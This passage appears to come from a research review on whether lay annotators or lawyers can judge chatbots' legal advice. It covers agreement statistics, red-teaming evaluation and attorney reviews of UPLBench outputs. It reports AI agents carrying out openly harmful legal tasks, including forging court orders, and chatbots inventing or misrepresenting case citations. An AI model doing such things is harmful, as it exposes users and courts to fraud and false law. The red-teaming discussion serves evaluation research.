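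The 96% is also weaker evidence than it seems because many of the answers were predictable. Neither group ever agreed that a policy ruled a practice out, so every accepted answer was either "yes" or some version of "unclear". Someone who gave the students' most common answer to each question, without reading the policies, would have matched the students on 165 of the 194 items, or 85%.

In a follow-up, Wilson and colleagues used software to highlight the paragraphs most relevant to each question in 12 of the policies. The students had agreed on 90 items in these policies. Crowdworkers reached an accepted answer on 64 of them without highlighting, 66 with ten paragraphs highlighted and 63 with five. Highlighting should have helped more if the crowdworkers had mainly been overlooking the right passages, so they probably had more trouble deciding what the passages meant than finding them.

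### What pooling can and can't correct

Pooled answers can be much more accurate than those of individual readers. Suppose each of ten crowdworkers has a 70% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least eight of them will agree on the right answer about 38% of the time and on the wrong one about 0.2% of the time. The 80% rule therefore leaves most questions unresolved, but more than 99% of the answers it accepts are right.

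This works only if the crowdworkers make different mistakes. If a clause misleads seven readers in ten in the same way, the panel will accept the wrong reading about 38% of the time and almost never accept the right one. Legal terms can easily cause shared mistakes. In contract law, for example, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, but a panel of lay readers might well agree that it means thoughtfulness, and adding more crowdworkers would only make the panel more confident in that mistake.

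*Calpric* (Qiu, Lie and Austin, 2023), which describes a system for training software to read the privacy policies of Android apps, also used an 80% rule. Ten crowdworkers and ten law students received 600 short labelling tasks, each about a single passage from a policy. They marked whether the passage said the company collected, shared or stored a certain kind of data, said it didn't, offered users a choice, was ambiguous or didn't mention the matter.

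The crowdworkers' and law students' results were almost identical. The researchers could accept 81% of the crowdworkers' labels, of which 98% were accurate, and 83% of the students', of which 99% were accurate. An accepted label cost $0.92 from the crowdworkers and $8.20 from the students, about nine times as much. Accuracy again meant agreement with law students, because the correct answers came from an earlier collection that other law students had labelled.

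The crowdworkers needed a good deal of help to reach that result. They had to pass qualification tests, and software had already cut the policies into short, relevant passages. In a smaller experiment with three policies, Qiu and colleagues found that individual crowdworkers' labels, before any pooling, were 55% accurate when the crowdworkers had to find and label sentences in a whole policy, 63% when they worked from paragraphs and 78% when they worked from passages that Calpric had selected. Some had read "We do not track your location unless we have your opt-in consent" as a flat denial because they stopped at the word "location".

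Short passages also remove some of the legal difficulty, because a reader who sees only one can't check how the policy defines its terms or notice that another clause contradicts the passage. Qiu and colleagues looked for conflicts in 115 policies and found contradictory labels in 12% of them. In some, the company denied collecting a kind of data and later said it would share that data if the law required. A lawyer reviewing a long conversation with a chatbot has to look for the same kind of conflict, such as advice in the fourth answer that doesn't account for a warning in the first.

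### Why the studies seem to conflict

Reidenberg and colleagues found important differences between groups, while the later studies found near-perfect agreement. One reason is that the later researchers set aside the items on which people disagreed. Wilson and colleagues excluded items that divided the students and counted accuracy only where the crowdworkers reached 80% agreement. Calpric's designers discarded passages on which annotators didn't agree or, after several attempts, marked them as ambiguous and kept them out of the training data. Reidenberg and colleagues treated such disagreements as their main finding. They also included privacy experts, the group that differed from the others, and the later studies did not.

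The three studies only partly support a common explanation for their results, that crowdworkers can handle closed questions about what a text says but struggle with ambiguous wording and with questions about legal effect. All three used closed questions, and people's answers still diverged when the wording was unclear, so a fixed list of answers doesn't make a question easy. Crowdworkers would probably do worse on questions about legal effect, such as whether a policy complied with a statute or whether a company could enforce it, but none of the studies included such questions.

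*Fighting the Fog* (2021) also supports the point about wording. Its researchers asked ordinary readers about disclosures that companies make under the California Consumer Privacy Act. About 81% agreed with the researchers' consensus on one question about data sharing, but only 64% did on another. Some policies listed the kinds of data a company shared and the kinds of companies that received it without connecting the two lists, so readers assumed that every kind of recipient got every kind of data. Few readers mentioned legal knowledge when they explained their answers.

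A question about wording can also become one about legal effect, because the California law gives "sharing" a special meaning tied to targeted advertising. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may not know such definitions. Ten crowdworkers asked whether a company "shares" data could all agree on an answer that is sensible in everyday English but wrong under the statute.

Some legal questions, though, depend on how laypeople read a text. Qiu and colleagues point out that under Canadian privacy law, consent is valid only if the people a company deals with could reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. Reidenberg and colleagues argue that a privacy policy that misleads the public could be legally deceptive even if experts can understand it. American courts accept consumer surveys as evidence in false-advertising cases. So crowdworkers can supply evidence that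 a lawyer can't about whether a chatbot's answer would mislead a reasonable customer, but a lawyer still has to decide whether that is the right legal test.

### Whose advice do lay people trust?

Preference judgments are more demanding than questions about what a text says, and annotators who don't know the law have to rely on other signs, such as tone and apparent expertise. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) tested how lay people respond to legal advice from a lawyer and from a model.

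The researchers prepared 18 questions on British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit legal advice forum. ChatGPT-4o answered each question, as did one of three lawyers specializing in these areas. Every participant in the first two experiments read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. The effect size in the table is the average difference between a person's ratings of the model's answers and the lawyers' answers, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person.

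| Experiment | Participants | Source of the advice | Model's average rating | Lawyers' average rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and a second sample showed the same result. The difference was small, at half a point or less, and people rated both kinds of advice highly. When the researchers revealed the source, the gap nearly disappeared, mostly because participants rated the lawyers' advice higher. Some may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer more.

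In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. They did slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, a typical participant would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time.

Schneiders and colleagues couldn't tell whether people preferred the model's answers for their style or their content, because they let each source write naturally instead of matching the answers for length and complexity. The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and the model's 124, so the familiar tendency to reward longer text doesn't explain the preference. The model's answers were also harder to read, and people may have mistaken difficult prose for good advice. The model's answers averaged 72 on a readability index where higher scores mean harder text, and the lawyers' averaged 57.

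The three lawyers were unpaid, one was an author of the study, and they had to write much shorter advice than a client would normally receive. Three is also too few to represent how lawyers write. More importantly, the researchers didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show that people preferred worse advice.

One published example shows what a lay reader could miss. A man asked about his father's ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted that name and explained what the law supposedly prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. The model's answer looks at least as authoritative as the lawyer's to someone who knows neither statute.

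Schneiders and colleagues didn't ask any lawyers to rate the answers, so lawyers might share the lay preference. Participants also rated answers one at a time, whereas annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The results are still a reason to be cautious about training a reward model on lay preferences, since it could learn to favour confident, formal prose.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

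Red-teamers also have to judge whether the model failed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic gave this job to 324 American crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks meant to provoke the company's models into saying harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Anthropic trained a preference model on these lay judgments and used it to make its chatbots safer.

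At the end of each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues later had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations again. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Across the crowdworker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the crowdworker, who had a stake in the result. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement.

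The low agreement may have come from the missing definition, the raters' lack of expertise, or both. Without a comparison group of specialists, nobody can tell how much each contributed, and lawyers don't always agree with one another either. Ganguli and colleagues noted that instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine are hard to judge without knowing about weapons or chemistry. Legal requests pose the same problem. If a model explains how to hide assets from creditors, a crowdworker can see that it complied but probably can't tell whether the scheme would work or which law it would break.

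Anthropic's payment method also affected what the crowdworkers produced. Most earned a fee for each set of five conversations, so working faster earned them more. Some reused a template that asked for an insult beginning with a certain letter, changing only the target and the letter. About 50 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. A large collection of this kind can therefore reflect the habits of a small group and may contain very few of the ordinary questions that lead a chatbot to give unlawful answers.

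Even experts will disagree if they define harm differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated evaluator instead.

Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running an automated attack on two older Llama models from Meta and scoring the 1,040 replies with eight evaluators that the papers had used. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, at 4.4% against 1.9%, though that gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. The lead author's labels showed little difference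 between the two models.

Some evaluators counted any reply that didn't refuse as a successful attack, while others looked for text that could plausibly cause harm. When an attack asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story as violent, and two others treated it as a parody. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On one five-point scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3% when only 5s did.

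These differences would distort a comparison between lawyers and crowdworkers. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter ordering a tenant to leave by Friday, and the chatbot writes a courteous one. A crowdworker checking for harmful language may see nothing wrong, while a lawyer checking for legal risk may see an unlawful threat of eviction. Because they answered different questions, their labels don't show whether the crowdworker could have spotted the threat if asked to look for legal risk.

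Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, check the evaluator against a small set of human labels and report what the annotators knew about the subject. The lead author alone provided their human labels. They acknowledge that an annotator may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. A fabricated claim about that country's law would be at least as hard to catch.

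### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have asked lawyers and crowdworkers to label the same outputs from current models for legal risk. Several studies have used one group without the other. Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 preference judgments and 1,539 rubric scores from practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience, but these concerned legal quality rather than legal risk. In *AIReg-Bench*, legal experts assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is closer to legal risk, but they read technical documentation rather than chatbot answers. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as written by a person or by an AI. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), 35 crowdworkers checked a language model's ratings of the evidence in legal cases.

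A study to fill this gap would start with an answer key that didn't depend on either group, because using the lawyers' majority view as the key would build their advantage into the test. In their work on unauthorized practice, Escher and colleagues built their chatbot conversations from decided court cases. Researchers could do the same for housing discrimination, debt collection and defamation, writing the conversations so that the court's reasoning clearly covers what the chatbot says. The key would be only as good as that match, and it would cover only questions that courts have already settled.

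Practising lawyers licensed in the relevant state, law students and crowdworkers would then label the same outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Some questions would be about the text, such as whether the chatbot told the tenant to stop paying rent. Others would be about its legal effect, such as whether a landlord who followed the advice would break the law. If the usual explanation is right, the crowdworkers should nearly match the lawyers on the first kind of question and do worse on the second. Another group of crowdworkers would get a short checklist written by a lawyer, to test how much written instructions can narrow the gap.

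About 200 outputs would usually be enough to distinguish a group that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%. But the sample would need plenty of risky outputs. If only 5% were unlawful, an annotator who passed everything would be 95% accurate and miss every failure. The researchers should therefore report missed violations and false alarms separately, for both individuals and pooled panels. They should also report the share of outputs on which each panel failed to agree, because under an 80% agreement rule, a panel could look highly accurate by leaving the hardest outputs unlabelled.

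## Which failures do legal experts catch that others miss?

Attorneys who reviewed chatbots' legal advice objected mainly to omissions, such as questions the chatbots should have asked and dangers they should have mentioned. An omission is harder to notice than an invented court case, because every sentence in the answer may be true. But nobody appears to have shown the same conversations to people without legal training, so it is unclear how many of these faults they would miss.

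The most detailed evidence comes from UPLBench, the test that Escher and colleagues built from court decisions on unauthorized practice of law.

### From court decisions to test conversations

The 65 decisions came from 33 state and federal courts and concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. In these fields, people can lose their homes or be deported because of bad advice. Escher and colleagues summarized each decision much as law students "brief" a case, recording the facts, the court's reasoning, the outcome and any harm to the client.

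In one Ohio case, a foreclosure-assistance company drafted a court document for a married couple and told them to file it themselves. The company had to refund their $995 fee and stop giving legal advice in the state. In the test version, a homeowner tells the chatbot that he and his wife are behind on their mortgage and don't know how to respond to the foreclosure. He asks which documents to file, then asks the chatbot to write them, and finally asks what other authorities to cite. In half of the conversations, he also mentions that they live in Ohio.

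Each request had its own rubric. The chatbot could explain how foreclosure works and list the usual options, but it crossed into legal advice if it named the document this couple should file, supplied a template or cited a specific case to support their claims. The researchers also changed names, dates and sums of money because some chatbots had recognized the cases in early trials and might have repeated the court's ruling instead of dealing with the request.

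The 23 models produced 26,910 responses. Labelling them by hand would have taken almost 31 weeks of full-time work, so an LLM judge applied the rubrics. It classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Immigration had the lowest rate of any legal field, at 52%.

The researchers wrote the requests to elicit exactly what the courts had prohibited, so the 58% figure doesn't show how often chatbots give legal advice in ordinary legal conversations. The average also gives a small model from 2023 as much weight as one from October 2026. The percentages are approximate, because the judge's labels matched those of two researchers less closely than the researchers' labels matched each other.

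Newer models gave legal advice more often. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped its instruction to avoid legal advice. That probably contributed to the increase, although the models also differ in other ways, such as size.

About 81% of responses mentioned consulting a lawyer or legal aid organization, but only 61.5% clearly recommended it. For 22 of the 23 models, such referrals became less common after the first message, by a median of 12.6 points. A tester who reads only the first reply may therefore think a chatbot is more cautious than it is.

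### What the four attorneys found

A high rate of legal advice doesn't show that the advice was bad, so Escher and colleagues recruited one immigration attorney, one foreclosure attorney and two personal injury attorneys to judge its quality. Each read ten conversations in their own field, in which models from five companies responded to each of two court cases. The attorneys read the original court decision first and saw the researchers' rubrics and labels beside each conversation. They wrote open-ended comments, which two of the researchers sorted into themes.

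Attorneys in all three fields found that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. In a car accident case, for example, neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor an older DeepSeek model asked about neurological injuries. A personal injury attorney explained that laypeople "just focus on broken bones" or whatever seems most serious to them. A claimant who settles before anyone asks about headaches or memory loss may get nothing for a brain injury.

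The foreclosure attorney objected that the chatbots accepted the user's account of the problem. When a homeowner asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of the house, four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended steps that would halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would first have asked about the homeowner's finances, because delay helps only if the owner can use the time, for example to arrange an alternative to foreclosure or to sell the house privately at a better price. Someone who files for bankruptcy but still can't afford the mortgage may lose the house anyway a few months later.

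Some of the immigration advice could have exposed users to deportation. An application tells the government where a person lives and often reveals that they have no lawful status, so filing a hopeless one can be worse than filing nothing. The chatbots described the formal process without accounting for how risky taking part had become. Some also listed too few forms. The immigration attorney warned that the authorities might reject an application with missing forms, or accept it and deny it later.

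The same attorney objected when an OpenAI model offered to fill out a form and asked about the user's visa, arrests and past removals from the country. The attorney's quoted objection is about the lack of confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege generally doesn't cover what a user types into a chatbot. Escher and colleagues describe such information as unnecessary for giving legal advice, though a lawyer completing the form would need to ask many of the same questions. Only one of the reviewed conversations contained this fault, but a text search of the other responses found six more models that asked whether the user or a relative had been deported.

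A chatbot can fail by asking too little or too much. An annotator judging legal quality might reward a question about arrests, while one judging legal risk might penalize it. A developer that doesn't specify which of the two to judge will get contradictory labels.

Some advice could have got the user into legal trouble. Meta's Llama 4 Scout recommended threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state's insurance department. A personal injury attorney said that attorneys "definitely can't do that" and that it might count as extortion. Many laypeople would probably see the threat as ordinary firmness.

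The attorneys also found invented material, such as immigration documents that don't exist, but they were more concerned about how the chatbots dealt with users. They did like some features, such as lists of resources and encouragement to seek help.

This review is better evidence that the faults exist than of how common they are. Escher and colleagues don't report how many conversations contained each fault. Reading a court decision about harmful advice and seeing the researchers' labels may have made the attorneys more critical. Lawyers also have a stake in the question. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers make more complaints about unauthorized practice than consumers do. Still, the foreclosure attorney's objection applied to some of the strongest models available in July 2026, so the faults weren't confined to old or small models.

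### What experts wanted chatbots to ask

An earlier group of experts raised several of the same concerns. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong and colleagues held seven workshops in August 2023 with 12 attorneys, four law faculty members, three law students and a researcher. They prepared 33 questions a layperson might ask, drawn from a Reddit forum and legal practice, and sample responses ranging from refusing to help to recommending a course of action.

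The experts named 25 considerations that should affect a chatbot's response, including where the user lives, what the user is trying to do and who else might get hurt. One law faculty member was nervous about a chatbot giving advice when "so many facts are missing." Others warned that a court could order the company to hand over users' conversations. They also worried that people can act on legal advice immediately, for instance by firing an employee, whereas a patient usually needs a professional's help to get treatment.

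Most of the experts preferred that a chatbot give legal information rather than judge a user's case. In their view, it could explain that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but shouldn't decide whether a user who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking had broken that law. Experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored answers, so the failures that lawyers report to a developer may depend partly on whether they like using AI.

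Some of what the attorneys knew was very local. One described a religious federal judge in Washington State and claimed that beginning a sentencing hearing with a prayer helped a Christian defendant. No statute contains that advice, and a lawyer from another city probably wouldn't know it. A developer would need someone who practises in that court to notice when a model leaves out this kind of advice.

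The two groups worked independently and three years apart, so their shared concern about missing facts probably doesn't come from the UPLBench labels. But Cheong and colleagues asked how a chatbot should respond, rather than which errors the experts could find in finished answers. They also acknowledge that no ordinary users of legal services took part.

### Invented cases and real cases that don't fit

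Researchers have measured citation errors far more often than missing facts. In a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. A later evaluation of commercial legal research tools found such errors in 17% to 33% of queries, though some of the tools had been advertised by their makers as free of them. Those systems are now old, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites newer research in which the rate of false citations didn't fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

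Courts are still finding these errors. By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't measure an error rate, because they include only errors that someone caught, and both the use of AI and the scrutiny of it have grown. In these matters, courts have sanctioned lawyers as well as people representing themselves, so legal training doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an invented case.

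A search of a free database such as CourtListener will often expose an invented case, but other citation errors take more work to find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts them by type and rates how hard each is to verify. A citation may combine the name of one case with the number of another, point to the wrong page, or include a quotation that isn't in the opinion. A patient reader with access to the text can check all of these. It is harder to tell whether a real case supports the chatbot's claim.

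A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described how an AI tool can misrepresent a case it cites. A lawyer might ask an AI tool in Westlaw or Lexis whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that it says accepts the defence under certain conditions. But the lawyer would read the case and find that it doesn't say that. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that a model can misstate a court's holding even when it has the right document.

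Laypeople can open the same opinion but may not be able to tell the court's holding from its summary of one side's argument. They may also be tempted to ask another chatbot. Escher and colleagues cite research on Reddit users who did this or didn't check at all. A second chatbot is poor protection, since the frontier models tested for *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) accepted 40% to 63% of citations to cases that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

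### Wrong date, wrong place, wrong deadline

A rule can be real and accurately quoted but out of date. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that after South Korea reorganized its fire-safety code in 2022, search engines often ranked pages with the old code highest because those pages had collected years of clicks, and models such as GPT-4o often gave obsolete standards. A careful layperson who checked a model's answer with a web search could therefore find the same outdated standard and feel reassured.

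Catching this error didn't take a lawyer, however. Chae and colleagues, who are data scientists, avoided the old rules by using the government's official legal database. They don't report how often models gave outdated answers to ordinary users.

Having the right document may not be enough to answer a legal question. Under Korean rules, whether a storey counts as "windowless" depends on its floor area, but a separate building decree defines how to measure that area. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that depended on two linked provisions, then withheld one of them, so the correct response was that the question couldn't be answered. Models adapted to the field were more likely to invent an answer. A lay reader who saw only the first provision might well accept that answer, since "floor area" doesn't sound like a term that needs a definition.

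Jurisdiction causes similar errors. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of legal errors by AI agents, separates confusion about where a law applies from inventing a law. When Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager still had a job, its answer opened with the assumption that the user was in California. A reader in Texas could spot that immediately, but not if the model had applied California law without mentioning the state.

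Deadlines can be wrong in the same way. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes an answer that gives 30 days to appeal and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The source is real and relevant, but the answer is too broad because the 30 days apply to most civil cases, while a federal criminal defendant normally has 14. A convicted defendant who relied on the answer could file 16 days late. A layperson could find the shorter limit by reading the rule, but wouldn't know to look for one if the chatbot never mentioned a deadline.

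People without lawyers may also ask questions that contain mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they often leave out facts or rely on popular misconceptions about the law, which the model may then accept. Users are unlikely to catch an error they introduced themselves. This is a prediction, not a measured result, but it fits the foreclosure attorney's complaint that chatbots tried to stop the sale without asking whether stopping it would help.

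### Lawful-looking requests with unlawful aims

A request can also look like routine legal work but have an unlawful purpose. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software to carry out tasks such as drafting court filings and sending email. They gave the agents 200 harmful legal tasks with the aim stated openly. Each agent carried out between 1.5% and 24% of them. None carried out any of the harmful tasks in a similar test on finance.

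Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity in legal work, where an unlawful strategy can look like a lawful but aggressive one. For example, a prosecutor may argue that a defendant is likely to flee, but a memo that bases that argument on the defendant's immigration status may be discriminatory. Lawyers often write one-sided settlements, but one with a deliberately hidden clause may be fraudulent.

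This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Every agent produced some forged court orders when asked, at rates from 15% to 50%, and forging a judge's order is not aggressive advocacy. Chen and colleagues point out that a forged order looks just like a real one on the page. A lawyer who saw only the finished document might therefore miss a problem that would be obvious to a layperson who knew it was forged. For some tasks, knowing the purpose of the request matters more than knowing the law. Software decided whether the agents had completed each task, so the study measures what agents will do rather than what lawyers notice.

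### What a lay reader could catch

The table sets out what a lay reader could probably catch. The second and third columns are inferences, because the studies didn't test lay readers on these failures.

| Failure | Could a lay reader catch it? | What would help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Usually, by checking | A free case-law database or the official statute | Courts have caught lawyers as well as laypeople citing invented cases, according to *Commit or Abstain?* |
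| Real authority that doesn't support the claim | Sometimes | The full opinion, and a lawyer if the holding is unclear | A public defender found such errors by reading the cases; models often miss them, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* |
| Outdated law | Yes, with the right source | The current official text, rather than a general web search | Chae and colleagues found old rules at the top of search results |
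| Wrong jurisdiction | Yes, if the answer names the place | A requirement that the chatbot state which place's law it is using | *LexAgentHallu* lists the error separately; the California example shows a visible assumption |
| Missed deadline | A wrong deadline, perhaps; an unmentioned one, probably not | The official rule, or a lawyer's list of deadlines for that type of case | The 30-day appeal rule shows how a real source can mislead |
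| Missing facts | Probably not without help | A lawyer's checklist of questions for that type of case | The attorneys in Escher and colleagues' review and the experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops both raised it |
| Lawful-looking request with an unlawful aim | Yes, if the aim is obvious; less often if it depends on a legal rule | The purpose of the request and a list of prohibited tactics | Chen and colleagues found that agents carried out some openly harmful tasks |

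A lay reader could catch most of these failures more reliably with a document prepared by someone else. A lawyer may need to write the checklist of questions about a car accident, for example, but doesn't necessarily have to read every conversation. However, the checklist would cover only problems the lawyer had foreseen, so it might miss an objection like the foreclosure attorney's, that the homeowner's question was the wrong place to start.

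### Could only a lawyer have caught them?

Escher and colleagues didn't ask laypeople to review the conversations, so their study can't show that laypeople would have missed what the attorneys found. Someone who has had a concussion might also have wondered why the chatbot didn't ask about head injuries. A housing counsellor would probably have asked about the homeowner's budget. And many people would hesitate to tell a chatbot about their arrests, whether or not they had heard of attorney-client privilege.

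The objection doesn't affect the findings about the chatbots themselves, because those don't depend on what a layperson would have noticed. The models gave legal advice in more than half of the test responses, newer models did so more often, and attorneys found serious faults in a sample of the conversations.

The case for needing a lawyer is strongest when spotting a failure takes knowledge that isn't in the conversation. A lay reader may not realize that a letter threatening to report an insurer might be extortion. Given a list of immigration forms, they may not know which ones are missing or how the authorities have been treating applicants. They could also get this knowledge from a lawyer's written guide or an experienced caseworker.

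There is also some direct evidence that laypeople overlook omissions. In Wilson and colleagues' study of privacy policies, crowdworkers agreed far less often than law and policy students that a policy was unclear or silent about sharing location data. This is the closest available comparison, but noticing a gap in a privacy policy differs from noticing that a chatbot should have asked about head injuries.

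The court decisions behind UPLBench provide weaker support. They describe real people who relied on legal help from nonlawyers and were sometimes seriously harmed. Presumably, at least some of them didn't recognize the danger in time. But people who spotted bad advice and ignored it would rarely appear in a court decision, so the cases can't show how often laypeople are fooled. Schneiders and colleagues found that laypeople preferred a model's advice, but this doesn't show how often they are fooled either, because the researchers didn't check whether the advice was correct.

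Laypeople can catch invented citations by looking up the cases, and some lawyers have filed invented citations without checking them. Time and the habit of checking seem to matter more here than a law degree.

The UPLBench review also lacked a comparison with human lawyers. The attorneys judged the chatbots by professional standards, but a busy lawyer answering the same three messages might also forget to ask about a head injury. Having attorneys review replies from both lawyers and chatbots, without knowing who wrote each one, would show which faults are specific to chatbots.

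## How far do lawyers agree with one another?

Lawyers agree closely when they check an answer against a court's decision, but only moderately when they grade legal essays or classify a judge's reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from law schools, where by the 1960s researchers were having several people grade the same exam. A developer who has one lawyer score each answer has the same problem as a law school with one examiner per exam, because another lawyer might have given a noticeably different score.

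### Measuring agreement

Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 chatbot answers and flag the unlawful ones. Each flags ten, but only four are the same. The lawyers agree on those four and on the 84 that neither flagged, so their *raw agreement* is 88%.

Two people who each flagged ten of the 100 answers at random would agree on about 82 of them, so 88% agreement is only six percentage points above chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each lawyer had flagged half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. A percentage such as the 66.2% agreement in JudgmentBench is therefore hard to interpret without the chance level. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more people, and a weighted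 kappa counts small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two lawyers it is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with numerical scores.

Researchers often measure agreement on scores with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. Some versions ignore differences in strictness. If one lawyer scores three answers 60, 70 and 80 and another scores them 50, 60 and 70, a version that measures only consistency gives 1, while a version that measures exact agreement gives 0.67.

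### Grading the same exam

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into contracts exams at 16 American law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all the professors' grades. The figure of 16 schools comes from the study's abstract, but *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, lists 17 professors.

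Klein and Hart described this as high agreement, and it may be for essays. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) found in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* that more than half of the variation in grades for student writing came from random error or readers' personal preferences. The comparable share for the law professors is roughly 42%, based on a reliability of 0.58.

Klein and Hart also asked two laymen to grade the essays. The laymen's average grades correlated with the professors' average at 0.63, only a little higher than the 0.56 for essay length alone. With a reliability of 0.58, one professor's grades should correlate with the average of the other professors' grades at about 0.74.

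People grading the same law exam answer can disagree widely. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking, a different grade"), Hufeld recruited 23 people to grade 15 students' answers to a practice exam on administrative law at the University of Munich. Each person graded ten answers, so every answer received 15 or 16 grades. On the German scale of 0 to 18 points, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Hufeld calculated that 42% of grades would fall within one point of an answer's average.

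The gap between the highest and lowest of 15 grades is wider than the typical gap between two graders. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points on average. That difference still matters because the pass mark is 4, so an answer that earns 5 from one grader could fail with another.

Hufeld removed the students' names, and all but one of the answers were typed, so handwriting and prejudice about names can't explain much of the spread. But he gave the graders only the case and a proposed solution, with no instructions on how to award points. They were unpaid volunteers, and he didn't require grading experience because German universities often hire first-time graders.

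Graders seem to agree more when they use a scheme that assigns points to each part of the expected solution. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) compared grading with and without such a scheme. According to Nagl, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it.

### Contracts, privacy policies and court opinions

More experienced lawyers don't necessarily agree with one another more. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) asked senior lawyers, junior lawyers and outsourced contract reviewers to check ten procurement contracts against a list of standards. They measured agreement using Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people's answers vary together. It was 0.72 for the senior lawyers, 0.77 for the junior lawyers and 1, the maximum, for the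 outsourced reviewers.

The difference in Cronbach's alpha between senior and junior lawyers is small, and alpha also depends on how many people are in each group. The outsourced reviewers all gave the same answers, yet they scored only 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed issues with false alarms. However, Martin and colleagues used the senior lawyers' majority view as the answer key, so the least consistent group decided what counted as a mistake.

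Law students also disagree about privacy policies. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) describes OPP-115, a collection of 115 policies, as a foundation for later software. Three law students independently labelled each policy. Their agreement, measured by kappa, varied with the kind of statement and fell as low as 0.49.

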